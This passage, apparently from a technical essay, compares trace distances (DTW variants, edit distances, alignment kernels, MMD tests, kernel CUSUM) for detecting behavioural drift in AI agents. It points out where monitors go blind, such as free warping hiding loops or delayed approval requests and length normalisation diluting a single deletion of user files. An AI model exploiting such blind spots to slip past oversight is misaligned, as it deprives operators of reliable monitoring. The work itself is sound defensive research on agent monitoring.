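earlier run:  R1 R2 R3 R4 R5 R6 E
later run:    R1 R2 E
```

DTW has to match every step with something, and R3, R4, R5 and R6 have no equal in the later run. Each adds at least 1 to the distance, so the distance is at least 4, and matching all four with R2 gives exactly 4. The change of encoding has raised the DTW distance from 0 to 4 with the same algorithm and the same agent, so what warping can hide depends on the encoding. With the graded costs of *AgentLTL*, the distance would be 2.

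File names only partly solve the problem, however. An agent that reads the same file fifty times still produces fifty identical symbols, which still merge. DTW then detects the healthy habit of reading several files but not the stuck loop, roughly the reverse of what an operator wants. File names also stop helping when the runs concern different tasks. Two runs of the earlier agent on unrelated bugs would each read six files that the other never touched, and their distance would be 6. A run with six reads and a run with two, again on unrelated bugs, are also at distance 6, so the drop from six reads to two would not affect the score.

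Another result of Kuszmaul's shows that a detail of logging can have a large effect on DTW distance. In his construction, each sequence gets a blank symbol before the first step, between every two steps and after the last one. Matching a step with a blank adds as much to the DTW distance as inserting or deleting that step adds to the edit distance. The DTW distance between the padded sequences then equals the edit distance between the original ones. To match one read with two reads, the path also has to match it with the blank between them, which adds 1 to the distance.

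Some agent logs already have this form. If the trace records each call to the model as a symbol M, the later run becomes `M R M R M E M`, and the DTW distance between the earlier and later runs is 4. Two teams could run the same program on the same agent and get distances of 0 and 4, because one logs only tool calls and the other also logs the model calls between them.

### Late events and single bad steps

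Free warping can also hide the difference between doing something on time and doing it late. Herrmann and Webb (2021), in *Amercing*, illustrate this with three series, S, T and U, each made up of five 1s and a single −1. The −1 is one place away from its position in S in series T, and two places away in U. Most people would call T more similar to S than U is, but the DTW distance from S is zero for both, because DTW can stretch or shrink the runs of 1s until the −1s line up.

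Suppose an agent that runs ten commands used to ask for the user's approval after the second and now asks after the eighth. Both traces become "command, approval, command" when repeated commands are merged, so the DTW distance between them is zero, even though the agent now runs six more commands before getting approval. The edit distance is 2 because the traces differ at two positions, but it would also be 2 if the approval had come only one command later than before.

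In series of numbers, free warping can match one point to a long stretch of the other series, which researchers call a pathological alignment or singularity. Deriso and Boyd (2019), in *A General Optimization Framework for Dynamic Time Warping*, call this a longstanding problem and regard such matches as errors. Samara, Laperre and colleagues (2021), however, argue that two series which differ in timing cannot align well without some singularities. In *The Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind*, they compared forecasts of solar wind speed with spacecraft measurements. They also found that small, fast fluctuations create more singularities, so they smoothed the measurements over 12 hours first. A trace of seconds per tool call has plenty of such fluctuations, so an operator who reads the warping path to find out what changed could easily mistake a singularity for a change in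 the agent.

A single serious step can also go undetected because it adds so little to the distance. If an agent deletes a folder of the user's files once in a run of 200 steps, that step adds 1 to the DTW distance, or 0.005 after division by length. Suppose that the normalised distances of unchanged runs have a standard deviation of 0.05. The deletion then raises the run's distance by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to notice. Even if every new run contained such a deletion, it would take about 400 runs for their average distance to be two standard errors above a known baseline.

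Dividing by length causes this dilution, so it affects edit distance too. The operator can raise the local cost of dangerous steps. If a deletion has a local cost of 40 instead of 1, the distance for the same run changes by 0.2. But this requires a list of dangerous steps, and with that list it is simpler to raise an alarm whenever one of them occurs.

### What warping does not hide

DTW can change when a value occurs but never the value itself. If a numeric series moves to a new level and stays there, no amount of stretching will remove the difference. Suppose that every value in the old series is at most *u* and every value in the new one is at least *u* + δ. Each matched pair then costs at least δ, and a path through series of lengths *n* and *m* has at least as many pairs as the longer series has points, so

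$$\text{DTW} \geq \delta \cdot \max(n, m)$$

Suppose an agent's daily average was between 10 and 12 steps per run in one month and between 15 and 18 in the next. DTW matches each day in one 30-day series to at least one day in the other, and every matched pair differs by at least 3 steps, so the distance is at least 3 × 30 = 90. In a toy example from Samara and colleagues, the distance stays at zero when one series is moved along the time axis with its end points fixed, but becomes positive when that series is raised by one unit.

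Rescaling the data can easily remove this protection. Holder and colleagues rescale every series to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 before they compare distances, which is sensible for grouping series by shape. An operator who copied that step and rescaled each month separately would remove the change in level before running DTW.

The bound also fails when the old and new values overlap. Take a daily count of failed tool calls that alternates between 1 and 9, with an average of 5. Later the count stays at 9 for three days each time before it falls back to 1, and the average rises to 7:

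```
earlier:  1 9 1 9
later:    1 9 9 9 1 9 9 9
```

The two series have the same merged form, so the DTW distance between them is zero even though failures have risen by 40%. The agent has more bad days, though they are no worse than before, and free warping treats the increase as a change of pace.

### Bands and weights

The oldest way to limit stretching is the Sakoe-Chiba band, which allows a path to use the cell (*i*, *j*) only if |*i* − *j*| ≤ *w*. Setting *w* = 0 forces a lockstep comparison, and a large enough *w* gives free DTW. A band is good at detecting events that move a long way between traces of the same length. For the pair with 49 edits in one run and 49 reads in the other, a band of width 5 raises the distance from 0 to 43.

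A band doesn't help with the six reads. The path has to end at the cell (7, 3), which is four places from the diagonal. A band narrower than 4 excludes that cell, so the distance is undefined. A band of width 4 or more allows a path that matches all six reads with the two, so the distance is 0.

The band allows any amount of stretching within its width and none beyond it, which Herrmann and Webb consider crude. The distance between S and U is 8 with a band of width 1 and 0 with a band of width 2. Samara and colleagues chose their width using knowledge of the subject. The forecasts they studied got the arrival of fast solar wind wrong by up to about two days, so they allowed matches up to two days apart. An operator could choose a width for a daily metric in a similar way if past data showed how far its peaks usually move.

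Slope limits restrict the rate of stretching instead of the total displacement. Samara and colleagues describe one version that replaces the single horizontal and vertical moves with moves that advance one index by two and the other by one. One run can then go at most twice as fast as the other. Four reads would still align with two at zero distance, but six reads would have no valid alignment with two.

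Weighted DTW is a softer version of the band. It multiplies each local cost by a weight that rises with the distance from the diagonal:

$$c_w(i,j) = \frac{c(i,j)}{1 + e^{-g\,(|i-j| - \ell/2)}}$$

Here ℓ is the length of the series, and *g* controls how steeply the weight rises. For series of 100 points and *g* = 0.05, the default that Holder and colleagues use, a mismatch is multiplied by about 0.08 on the diagonal, 0.5 at 50 places away, and 0.92 at 99 places away.

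Weighted DTW multiplies the local cost by its penalty, so a perfect match, which has a local cost of 0, still adds 0 to the distance. In the central example every pair on the best path is a perfect match, so the weighted distance is 0 for every value of *g*. The same is true for S, T and U. Weighted DTW gives more weight to mismatches far from the diagonal, but it does not penalize stretching itself. When there are mismatches, the penalty depends on how long the path stays away from the diagonal. One extra search at the start of a run moves every later step off the diagonal, so later mismatches get more weight even if the agent never changes pace again.

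### A fixed charge for each stretch

Herrmann and Webb add the penalty instead of multiplying by it. In amerced DTW (to amerce is to fine), every move that advances only one of the two traces costs an extra ω:

$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j-1),\ D(i-1,j)+\omega,\ D(i,j-1)+\omega\}$$

In the central example, the path must advance six places in the earlier run but only two in the later one. At least four moves must therefore advance the earlier run alone, which adds at least 4ω to the distance. One path has exactly four such moves and no mismatches, so the distance is 4ω. A loop of fifty identical calls is at distance 49ω from a single call.

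For S, T and U, any ω between 0 and 4 gives the ordering people expect. Moving the −1 by one place needs one stretch before it and one after, so the distance between S and T is 2ω. Moving it by two places gives a distance of 4ω or 8, whichever is smaller, where 8 is the distance without warping, from two mismatches with a squared difference of 4 each. The agent that asks for approval six commands late gets a distance of 12ω, capped at 2. For small values of ω, the distance therefore grows with the delay, whereas edit distance does not.

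When the warping penalty ω is 0, the method is ordinary DTW. For traces of equal length, it approaches lockstep comparison as ω grows, and the distance never exceeds the lockstep distance. Agent traces usually differ in length, and the distance then grows without limit as ω increases, because every path adds at least ω for each step of the difference in length. A change in workload that lengthens the runs can therefore trigger the penalty as easily as drift can.

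Evidence that amerced DTW's penalty improves on free warping comes from classification. Herrmann and Webb used 112 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled time series. Their classifier gives each new series the label of the closest series in the training data, so its accuracy depends on the distance measure. Amerced DTW ranked significantly better than lockstep comparison, free DTW, banded DTW and weighted DTW. It also beat a hypothetical classifier that uses whichever of those four is most accurate on each dataset (*p* = 0.0004). *Parameterizing the cost function of Dynamic Time Warping* (2023) found that the advantage over DTW remains when both methods also tune how the local cost grows with the difference between two values.

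Later results make amerced DTW's advantage look less general. *Proximity Forest 2.0* (Herrmann, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier made of 100 decision trees that sort series by their distance to examples. Its average accuracy on 109 datasets was 0.840, compared with 0.789 for a nearest-neighbour classifier using tuned amerced DTW. The forest was better on 90 datasets and worse on 10. But when Herrmann and colleagues restricted the forest to one distance at a time, on 53 datasets, banded and free DTW both did better than amerced DTW. The benefit of the warping penalty thus seems to depend on how the classifier uses the distances.

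These benchmarks also differ from agent logs. Herrmann and Webb left out datasets whose series vary in length, and that variation is what makes the example with six reads difficult. They chose ω for each dataset by trying 100 values and keeping the one that best predicted the labels of the training series, but drift that has not happened yet has no labels. The range of values they tried also depends on the average lockstep distance between random pairs of series, which is undefined for traces of different lengths. Even with labels, the procedure can fail. On the Rock dataset, it selected an ω that was too small, and amerced DTW did much worse than lockstep comparison, which a larger ω would have reproduced.

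### Edit-type distances

Edit distance adds a penalty for every insertion and deletion, so it also penalizes repeats. Several distances adapt this idea to series of numbers, where exact matches are rare. Holder and colleagues describe five of them, which differ mainly in how they penalize an extra step.

Edit distance on real sequences (EDR) counts two values as equal if they differ by less than a threshold, and adds 1 for each insertion, deletion or mismatch. For tool names it is the ordinary edit distance, so the distance in the central example is 4. The longest common subsequence (LCSS) counts the steps that two runs share in the same order. The earlier and later runs share three, `R R E`. Dividing by the length of the longer run gives a distance of 1 − 3/7, or 0.57, but dividing by the length of the shorter run gives 1 − 3/3, or 0, which again doesn't reflect the change.

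Edit distance with real penalty (ERP) penalises an extra value by its distance from a fixed number. If that number is 0, even fifty extra steps with almost no output tokens add very little to the total. Move-split-merge (MSM) avoids this by adding a constant *c* for each repeated value, and more for an inserted value that lies outside the range of its neighbours. In a numeric version of the central example, with one value for reading and another for editing, the MSM distance is 4*c*. MSM also obeys the triangle inequality, so the puzzle of the three runs `R`, `W` and `W W W W W` cannot arise. Time warp edit distance (TWE) has separate penalties for editing and for matching points that are far apart in time, so it can penalise a repeat and a delay differently.

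The table compares the main methods on the central example.

| Method | Tool names only | Tool and file names |
|---|---|---|
| Free DTW | 0 | 4 |
| DTW in a band of width *w* | undefined if *w* < 4, otherwise 0 | undefined if *w* < 4, otherwise 4 |
| Weighted DTW | 0 | above 0, depending on *g* |
| Amerced DTW | 4ω | 4 + 4ω |
| Edit distance | 4 | 4 |

Only edit distance gives the same number in both columns. Amerced DTW penalizes an extra read of a new file twice, once for the stretch and once for the mismatch. An operator may want this, since reading a new file is a bigger departure than rereading an old one, but it means the choice of ω must take the encoding into account.

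There is some evidence in favour of the edit-type distances when there are no labels. Holder and colleagues grouped series from 112 datasets without using the labels, then checked how well the groups matched the labels. With k-means, MSM was the only elastic distance that did significantly better than lockstep comparison, and DTW did worse. With k-medoids, which represents each group by one of its members, every elastic distance improved, but MSM was again the best and DTW was still not significantly better than lockstep. Monitoring is more like this task than like classification, because the operator doesn't know in advance what a changed run looks like. But the test used short numeric series of equal length, so it is better evidence for trying MSM on token counts or durations than for any conclusion about tool calls.

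### Reporting the amount of warping separately

One can report the amount of stretching as a second number instead of adding a penalty to the distance. This number counts the moves that advance only one trace, and it equals 2*P* − *n* − *m* for a path with *P* pairs through traces of *n* and *m* steps. In the central example it is 14 − 10 = 4, so the operator would see a mismatch of 0 and a stretch of 4. Runs A and B from the previous section would have a mismatch of 1 and a stretch of 1, and the fifty-call loop would have a mismatch of 0 and a stretch of 49.

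Several paths may tie for the lowest mismatch, so the program should choose the one with the least stretching. Amerced DTW with a very small ω does this automatically. The stretch is also more informative when reported with its direction and the tool involved, as in "four fewer reads before the edit" instead of "4".

Researchers in other fields already separate the two quantities. Samara and colleagues plot the differences in time between matched points in one histogram and the differences in speed in another. Deriso and Boyd mention that the least warping needed to align two signals to a given accuracy can itself serve as a distance. *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Irradiance Forecasting Models from Sky Images* (2021) uses the temporal distortion index to evaluate forecasts of sunlight. The index is the area between the warping path and the diagonal, divided by the area under the diagonal,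 and it has separate parts for early and late forecasts. *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models* (2019) trains models on the sum of a DTW term for shape and a term based on this index for timing.

The area between the path and the diagonal can be large even when there are few stretches. For example, if an agent repeats one step early in a long run and skips a repeat near the end, the path makes only two non-diagonal moves but stays beside the diagonal for most of the run. The area is probably the better measure of how much later an agent asks for approval, and the number of stretches is probably better for finding loops and missing reads.

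A simpler way to get two numbers, suggested by Jain's work, is to merge consecutive repeats before running DTW and keep the lengths of the merged stretches as separate data. On the benchmark series Jain tested, merging barely changed the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier and often greatly reduced the computation. For example, it shortened two 720-reading series from kitchen appliances to 25 and 35 readings. For an agent, the merged traces would show whether the order of work had changed, and the lengths would show whether the agent had begun to loop or to read less.

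A plain count of reads also shows the drop from six to two, but the alignment path shows where in the run the reads went missing, for example before the first edit or only while the agent was checking the result. This is useful if the two have different causes.

### Deciding what a change of pace is worth

All of these remedies require a decision that can't be made from the logs. In amerced DTW, ω sets how much repetition counts relative to substitution. Four missing reads count as much as one wrong tool when ω = 0.25, but it takes a hundred when ω = 0.01. Herrmann and Webb recommend using expert knowledge where it exists, and say that how to choose ω outside classification is still an open question.

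One rate may not suit every tool. If an agent checks six times whether a build has finished and later checks only twice, the build server has probably become faster and the agent hasn't changed. But a fall from six reads to two may be a serious loss of care. An operator can set a separate ω for each tool, but that takes a dozen judgements instead of one, most of them made before seeing an agent go wrong in that way.

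Deriso and Boyd penalize both how far the alignment has shifted in total and how fast it is shifting. They propose choosing the two penalties by validation, which means holding back some of the data points, fitting the alignment to the rest, and checking how well it predicts the points held back. This works for numeric signals, where one can interpolate between points. It shows whether an alignment is too flexible for the data, but not whether the remaining difference in pace matters to anyone.

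Runs of the unchanged agent can also guide the choice of ω. A drop from six reads before an edit to two in a single run is unusual if the number is nearly always five to seven, but means little if it normally varies between one and ten, in which case a high ω would mostly add noise. The operator can use these runs to judge how unusual a change of pace is, but not how much harm it does. Reporting mismatch and stretch separately postpones the choice of ω, but the operator then needs a threshold for each number, and checking both produces more false alarms than checking one unless both thresholds are stricter.

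## The case for comparing whole populations of runs with alignment kernels

Drift is a difference between two populations of runs, and one run from each is a tiny sample. Suppose an agent used to read six files before an edit in 90% of its runs and two files in the rest, and now does each half the time. Two old runs would differ 18% of the time, and a new run would match an old one 50% of the time, so an operator learns little from comparing a single pair, however good the distance is.

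Averaging over many pairs is better, but the average distance between new and old runs can still miss drift. Suppose that half of an agent's runs first reproduce the bug with a test (`T R E T`) and half go straight to the code (`R E T`). After an update, every run goes straight to the code. The DTW distance between the two kinds of run is 1. Two old runs were 0.5 apart on average, and a new run is also 0.5 from an old one on average, so a chart of distances from old runs stays flat. The change shows up only in the average distance between two new runs, which is 0 rather than 0.5.

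A comparison of populations therefore needs three averages: old runs with old runs, new with new, and old with new. Positive-definite kernels, which are similarity functions equal to an inner product in some feature space, give a principled way to combine these averages, but DTW does not, at least not directly.

### What goes wrong with DTW

DTW can violate the triangle inequality even when the distances between runs are all nonzero. Take the runs `AAA`, `AB` and `BBB`. The distance from `AAA` to `AB` is 1, because only the B lacks a match, and the distance from `AB` to `BBB` is 1, because only the A lacks a match. But the distance from `AAA` to `BBB` is 3, which is more than 1 + 1.

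The usual way to turn a distance into a similarity is to take exp(−distance). For the result to be a positive-definite kernel *k*, every choice of runs $x_i$ and weights $c_i$ has to satisfy

$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(x_i,x_j) \ge 0$$

The sum is the squared length of a weighted combination of feature vectors, so it cannot be negative. Cuturi (2011), in *Fast Global Alignment Kernels*, attributes DTW's failure here to its violation of the triangle inequality. But a distance can violate the triangle inequality and still produce a positive definite kernel, as squared Euclidean distance does with the Gaussian kernel. The three runs above cause no contradiction either.

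The runs `A`, `B` and `BBB` show that e⁻ᵈ, where d is the DTW distance, is not a valid kernel. The distance between `B` and `BBB` is 0, so their similarity is 1 and a valid kernel would have to place them at the same point in feature space. They would then be equally similar to `A`, but their similarities to `A` are e⁻¹ (0.37) and e⁻³ (0.05). With weights of −0.3, 1 and −1 on the three runs, the weighted sum of similarities over all pairs, including each run with itself, is about −0.10, while a valid kernel never gives a negative sum.

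Suppose that every old run is `B`, while a sixth of the new runs are `A` and the rest are `BBB`. If an operator combines the three averages as kernel methods do, using exp(−DTW), the "squared distance" between the populations is −0.05. Two identical populations would score 0, so by this measure the old and new runs are closer than two identical populations.

Training a kernel classifier also relies on positive definiteness. In Cuturi's experiments, the table of similarities between training series (the Gram matrix) was fairly often not positive definite when the similarities were based on DTW, so he added a constant to its diagonal. This lets the software run, but the size of the constant depends on which series are in the table.

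### Summing over all alignments

Cuturi, Vert and colleagues (2006), in *A kernel for time series based on global alignments*, traced the difficulty to the minimum in DTW's definition, since an optimum over paths doesn't correspond to any feature vector. Their global alignment kernel (GAK) adds up the scores of all alignments:

$$K(a,b) = \sum_{P} \prod_{(i,j)\in P} \kappa(a_i,b_j), \qquad \kappa = e^{-c}$$

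Here *c* is the local cost defined earlier, so κ is 1 for a perfect match and smaller for a worse one. An alignment with total cost 3 contributes e⁻³. Two runs are similar under GAK if they have many good alignments, whereas DTW uses only the best one.

The program again fills in a table, with a sum where DTW has a minimum:

$$M(i,j) = \kappa(a_i,b_j)\,\big[M(i-1,j-1) + M(i-1,j) + M(i,j-1)\big]$$

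The table *M* starts with *M*(0,0) = 1 and zeros along the rest of the border, and its last cell is the kernel value. Filling the table takes *O*(*nm*) time, as for DTW.

The sum is not always a positive-definite kernel, but Cuturi and colleagues proved that it is one if κ/(1+κ) is positive definite. Their proof shows where this condition comes from. They stretch each trace by repeating any of its steps, so `R E` gives `R E`, `R R E`, `R E E` and so on without end. They then compare the stretched versions of two traces step by step, multiply the local similarities χ, and sum the products over all pairs of versions with the same length. If χ is positive definite and below 1 in size, the result is an inner product, because it compares two infinite lists of stretched versions.

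Now sort those pairs of versions by alignment. Walking through two stretched versions in lockstep visits the pairs of some alignment in order, each one or more times. A matched pair therefore contributes

$$\chi + \chi^2 + \chi^3 + \dots = \frac{\chi}{1-\chi}$$

Setting this equal to κ gives χ = κ/(1+κ), and the sum over stretched versions becomes GAK.

Tool names meet the condition. If κ is 1 for equal tools and a constant *q* between 0 and 1 for different ones, then κ/(1+κ) is ½ for equal tools and a smaller constant for different ones, so it is positive definite. The graded costs of *AgentLTL* also meet the condition, because the transformed similarity is a sum of three simple kernels: a constant, a bonus for the same tool, and a further bonus for the same arguments.

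Embeddings require a more careful choice of κ. The natural choice is the Gaussian kernel *g*, which Cuturi and colleagues reported behaved well in practice. Cuturi later found a set of ten points on which it fails the condition, and he replaced it with *g*/(2−*g*). This equals 1 when two steps are identical and about *g*/2 when they are far apart, so it changes the similarities only modestly. *Kernels for sequentially ordered data* (2016) instead changes the set of alignments in the sum, which makes the kernel positive definite, and argues that the usual definition of an alignment was somewhat arbitrary.

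### Six reads against two

Unlike free warping, GAK registers the drop from six reads before an edit to two. Let κ be 1 for equal tools and 0 for different ones, so that the kernel counts the alignments without a mismatch. The table fills up as follows, with the shorter run in the rows:

| | R | R | R | R | R | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
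| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **11** |

There are 11 ways to align the two runs without a mismatch. By the same count, the longer run has 1,683 perfect alignments with itself and the shorter run has 3. Raw kernel values therefore depend heavily on length, and the standard correction divides by the geometric mean of the two self-similarities:

$$\hat K(a,b) = \frac{K(a,b)}{\sqrt{K(a,a)\,K(b,b)}} = \frac{11}{\sqrt{1683 \cdot 3}} \approx 0.155$$

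A run now has similarity 1 with itself, and the kernel stays positive definite. The similarity to the six-read run falls steadily as reads disappear:

| Reads before the edit | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised GAK | 1 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.155 | 0.02 |
| DTW distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is an advantage over free warping for an operator who worries about loops and missing reads, and it needs no separate penalty for stretching. But the penalty for a repeat is now implicit in the number of alignments, whereas amerced DTW has a parameter for it.

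A κ of 0 for different tools is too strict for real use, because any alignment with a mismatch then contributes nothing, and two runs have a similarity above 0 only if their DTW distance is 0. With κ = e⁻¹ for different tools, which corresponds to a local cost of 1, the six-read and two-read runs have a similarity of 0.17. The four-step repair `S R E T` has a similarity of 0.71 to the same run with an extra search, 0.45 to the same run with a write in place of the edit, and 0.32 to the run with both changes. Losing four reads therefore lowers the similarity more than swapping a tool does. Nobody chose that ranking, though an operator might agree with it.

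### The same sum as a distance

Researchers who train models to produce time series often use a close relative of GAK, soft-DTW. It replaces DTW's minimum over path costs with a smooth version:

$$\text{SDTW}_\gamma(a,b) = -\gamma \log \sum_{P} e^{-\text{cost}(P)/\gamma}$$

Soft-DTW approaches ordinary DTW as γ approaches 0. The sum inside its logarithm is GAK with the local costs divided by γ, so soft-DTW equals −γ times the logarithm of that kernel.

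Blondel, Mensch and Vert (2021), in *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series*, point out that soft-DTW is awkward as a measure of difference because it can be negative and a series isn't always its own nearest neighbour. Both problems appear in the example of the reads. With γ = 1 and mismatches ruled out, the soft-DTW value is −log 3, or about −1.1, between the two-read run and itself, and −log 11, or about −2.4, between the two-read run and the six-read run. The longer run therefore counts as closer to the short run than the short run is to itself. A monitor that used soft-DTW as a distance from reference runs would tend to favour long traces.

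Their correction, the soft-DTW divergence, subtracts half of each run's soft-DTW value with itself. Written out, it is

$$D_\gamma(a,b) = -\gamma \log \hat K(a,b)$$

where $\hat K$ is the normalised kernel, so for the reads it is −log 0.155, or about 1.87. If the kernel is positive definite, the normalised value cannot exceed 1 and the divergence cannot be negative. Blondel and colleagues proved that it is zero only for identical series when the local cost comes from Cuturi's adjusted Gaussian kernel, or is the absolute difference between single numbers. For squared Euclidean cost, the most common choice, they conjectured but couldn't prove it. Someone who wants one distance per pair of runs can use this divergence. To compare populations, it is better to keep the kernel.

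### When every run resembles only itself

GAK can be too sensitive to length. A trace of ten `Bash` calls and a trace of twenty have a normalised similarity of only 0.08, even though every call in one perfectly matches every call in the other. Cuturi's rule of thumb is that the kernel can compare two series if neither is more than twice the length of the other. Agent traces often break that rule, because some requests take a couple of tool calls and others take dozens.

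If most pairs of runs have a similarity near 0, the Gram matrix has large values only on its diagonal. Weston, Schölkopf and colleagues (2003) explain in *Dealing with Large Diagonals in Kernel Matrices* that all runs are then nearly at right angles to each other in feature space, so a classifier can fit its training data by memorising them and learn nothing that carries over to new cases. A drift test loses power in this situation because old runs look no more like other old runs than like new ones.

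The best remedy depends on the cause. When all series have the same length, Cuturi recommends multiplying the local costs by a factor λ below 1. All similarities rise towards 1 as λ falls to 0, so a value between 0 and 1 should give a useful spread. This works only partly for traces of different lengths, because at λ = 0 the kernel depends only on their lengths.

Another remedy is to compress the values by taking the logarithm of the kernel, as Cuturi and colleagues did in their test on 3,724 recordings of spoken letters. A classifier with the log kernel got 5.4% of the test letters wrong, compared with 11.5% for a DTW-based similarity and 11.7% for a hidden Markov model, then a standard method in speech recognition. But taking the logarithm destroys positive definiteness, so they had to repair the Gram matrix afterwards. The result therefore supports summing over alignments more than the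 kernel's mathematical guarantees.

Weston and colleagues raised each similarity to a power between 0 and 1, then restored positive definiteness by describing each item by its similarities to all training items. They tested this on random strings of 20 letters, where one class tended to repeat letters. The original kernel misclassified 36% of test strings. Describing the strings this way, without the power, reduced that to 30%, and adding a power of 0.6 reduced it to 13%. They chose 0.6 because it did best of ten powers on the test strings, and they gave no general rule for choosing the power.

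In GAK, one very poor local match suppresses every alignment that passes through it. Amirahmadi, Geylan and colleagues (2025), in *A decoupled alignment kernel for peptide membrane permeability predictions*, changed the recurrence to apply κ only to diagonal moves, so that an alignment can step around a mismatch without penalty. They proved that the modified kernel is still positive definite and used it to predict which small proteins can pass through cell membranes. When the kernel is applied to agent runs, every alignment must still begin by matching the two runs' first steps, so if κ is 0 for different tools, two runs that start with different tools have a similarity of 0 whatever follows.

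Cuturi's faster variant, the triangular kernel, makes the length problem worse. It multiplies local similarities by a weight that falls to zero a fixed number of places from the diagonal, so two traces whose lengths differ by more than that number have a similarity of exactly 0. The weight saves time in the same way as a Sakoe-Chiba band.

For agent logs, it may be simplest to merge consecutive repeats, apply GAK to the merged traces, and multiply the result by a Gaussian kernel on the logarithm of the trace length. A product of positive-definite kernels is also positive definite, and this approach lets the operator decide how much length should matter.

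### Testing whether two populations differ

A kernel places each run at a point in feature space, so a population of runs has a mean there. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the means of two populations. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that its square needs only the three averages from the start of this section:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

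Here *x* and *x′* are independent old runs, and *y* and *y′* are independent new ones. In the example of the agent that stopped reproducing bugs, the two kinds of run have a normalised similarity of 0.35 (with κ = e⁻¹ for different tools). The squared MMD is therefore (1 − 0.35)/2, or about 0.32, even though the average distance from old runs did not change.

With *m* old runs and *n* new ones, the estimate is

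$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first two sums leave out each run's similarity to itself because including it would bias the estimate upwards. The estimate is right on average, so when the populations are equal it falls below zero about as often as above it. These negative values are only sampling noise, unlike the −0.05 that exp(−DTW) produced.

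An operator also needs to know how large the estimate would be by chance. A permutation test answers this without any assumption about the shape of the distributions:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of runs, old and new together, and store the table.
2. Calculate the squared MMD between the old and the new runs.
3. Shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among the runs and calculate it again from the same table. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
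4. Count the shuffles whose value is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. This is the *p*-value.
5. Raise an alarm if the *p*-value is below the chosen limit, such as 0.05.

If the agent hasn't changed, the labels are arbitrary and the value computed with the real labels is like the value from any other shuffle, so false alarms occur at most 5% of the time. This holds for any statistic, including one based on exp(−DTW). The positive-definite kernel doesn't affect false alarms, but it ensures that a change in the population raises the true value rather than lowering it.

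With 200 old and 200 new runs of 30 steps each, step 1 fills about 72 million table cells, which takes a compiled program seconds, and the shuffles need no new alignments. However, the test cannot detect drift in very small samples. With three old and three new runs, the *p*-value cannot fall below 0.10, because there are only 20 ways to assign the labels and swapping all the labels leaves the computed value unchanged. With four of each, the lowest possible *p*-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

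The guarantee depends on the runs being independent, as Gretton and colleagues assume. Fifty runs by one user in one repository on one afternoon are closer to one observation than to fifty. A change in workload can also produce a positive result.

After a significant result, the operator still has to find out what changed. The kernel can help through what Gretton and colleagues call the witness function, which is a run's average similarity to the old runs minus its average similarity to the new ones. The runs with the lowest values are the most typical of the new behaviour, so an engineer should read those first.

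Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon (2024), in *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection*, instead use GAK and related kernels to find single abnormal series by measuring each one's distance from a set of normal series. On 12 real data sets, their method did better when it measured the distance to the nearest normal series rather than to the average of all of them. Using the nearest normal run would probably also work better for an agent with several normal ways of working, but a detector of single abnormal runs can miss a change in how often the agent uses each one.

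### Comparing runs of the same tasks

Drift is a change in the traces an agent produces for a given task, and one version of MMD compares conditional distributions of this kind. Glaser, Paul and colleagues developed it in *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2024) to check whether a model proposes realistic protein sequences for a given three-dimensional structure. An agent's task corresponds to the structure and its trace to the sequence.

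Suppose the operator has each task's trace from both the old and the new agent. For two tasks *i* and *j*, with old traces *y* and new traces *ỹ*, the method calculates

$$h_{ij} = k_{\text{task}}(x_i,x_j)\,\big[k(y_i,y_j) + k(\tilde y_i,\tilde y_j) - k(y_i,\tilde y_j) - k(\tilde y_i,y_j)\big]$$

and averages over all pairs of tasks. The kernel on tasks gives more weight to pairs of similar tasks, so the method looks for the same change of behaviour on the same kind of work. To find the threshold, Glaser and colleagues flip the sign of each task's contribution at random. This amounts to swapping the old and new trace within a task, and never mixes traces from different tasks. A harder workload therefore cannot cause a false alarm. The price is that someone has to run both versions of the agent on the same tasks, which rules out most production traffic.

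### Watching a stream of runs

An operator who repeats a permutation test every day will eventually get a false alarm. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) adapts MMD to continuous monitoring. Its detector takes two new observations at a time and compares them with two drawn from a reference collection to get a very noisy estimate of the squared MMD. It subtracts a small constant δ from the estimate, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold *h*.

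Before a change, the total tends to fall by δ at each step, so it stays near zero. After a change, it rises on average by the squared MMD minus δ, so the detector reliably finds only changes whose squared MMD exceeds δ. In one simulated stream, with δ = 1/40 and *h* = 5, the variance rose fourfold at observation 200 and the detector raised its alarm at observation 225. The classical method, which requires knowing both distributions in advance, raised its alarm at observation 212.

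For the agent whose share of two-read runs rose from 10% to 50%, the squared MMD is 0.27 if κ is 0 for different tools. With the same settings, the total would rise by about 0.25 per pair of runs and reach 5 after roughly 40 runs. This is encouraging, but the calculation uses traces with only two patterns, and real traces are far more varied.

### Which populations a kernel can tell apart

Some kernels cannot detect certain differences between distributions, however large the sample. For example, Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance. Statisticians call a kernel characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Kernel Distribution Embeddings* (2016) shows that this property is essentially equivalent to two others that researchers had studied separately: universality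 (the kernel's functions can approximate any function in a suitable class) and a strict form of positive definiteness.

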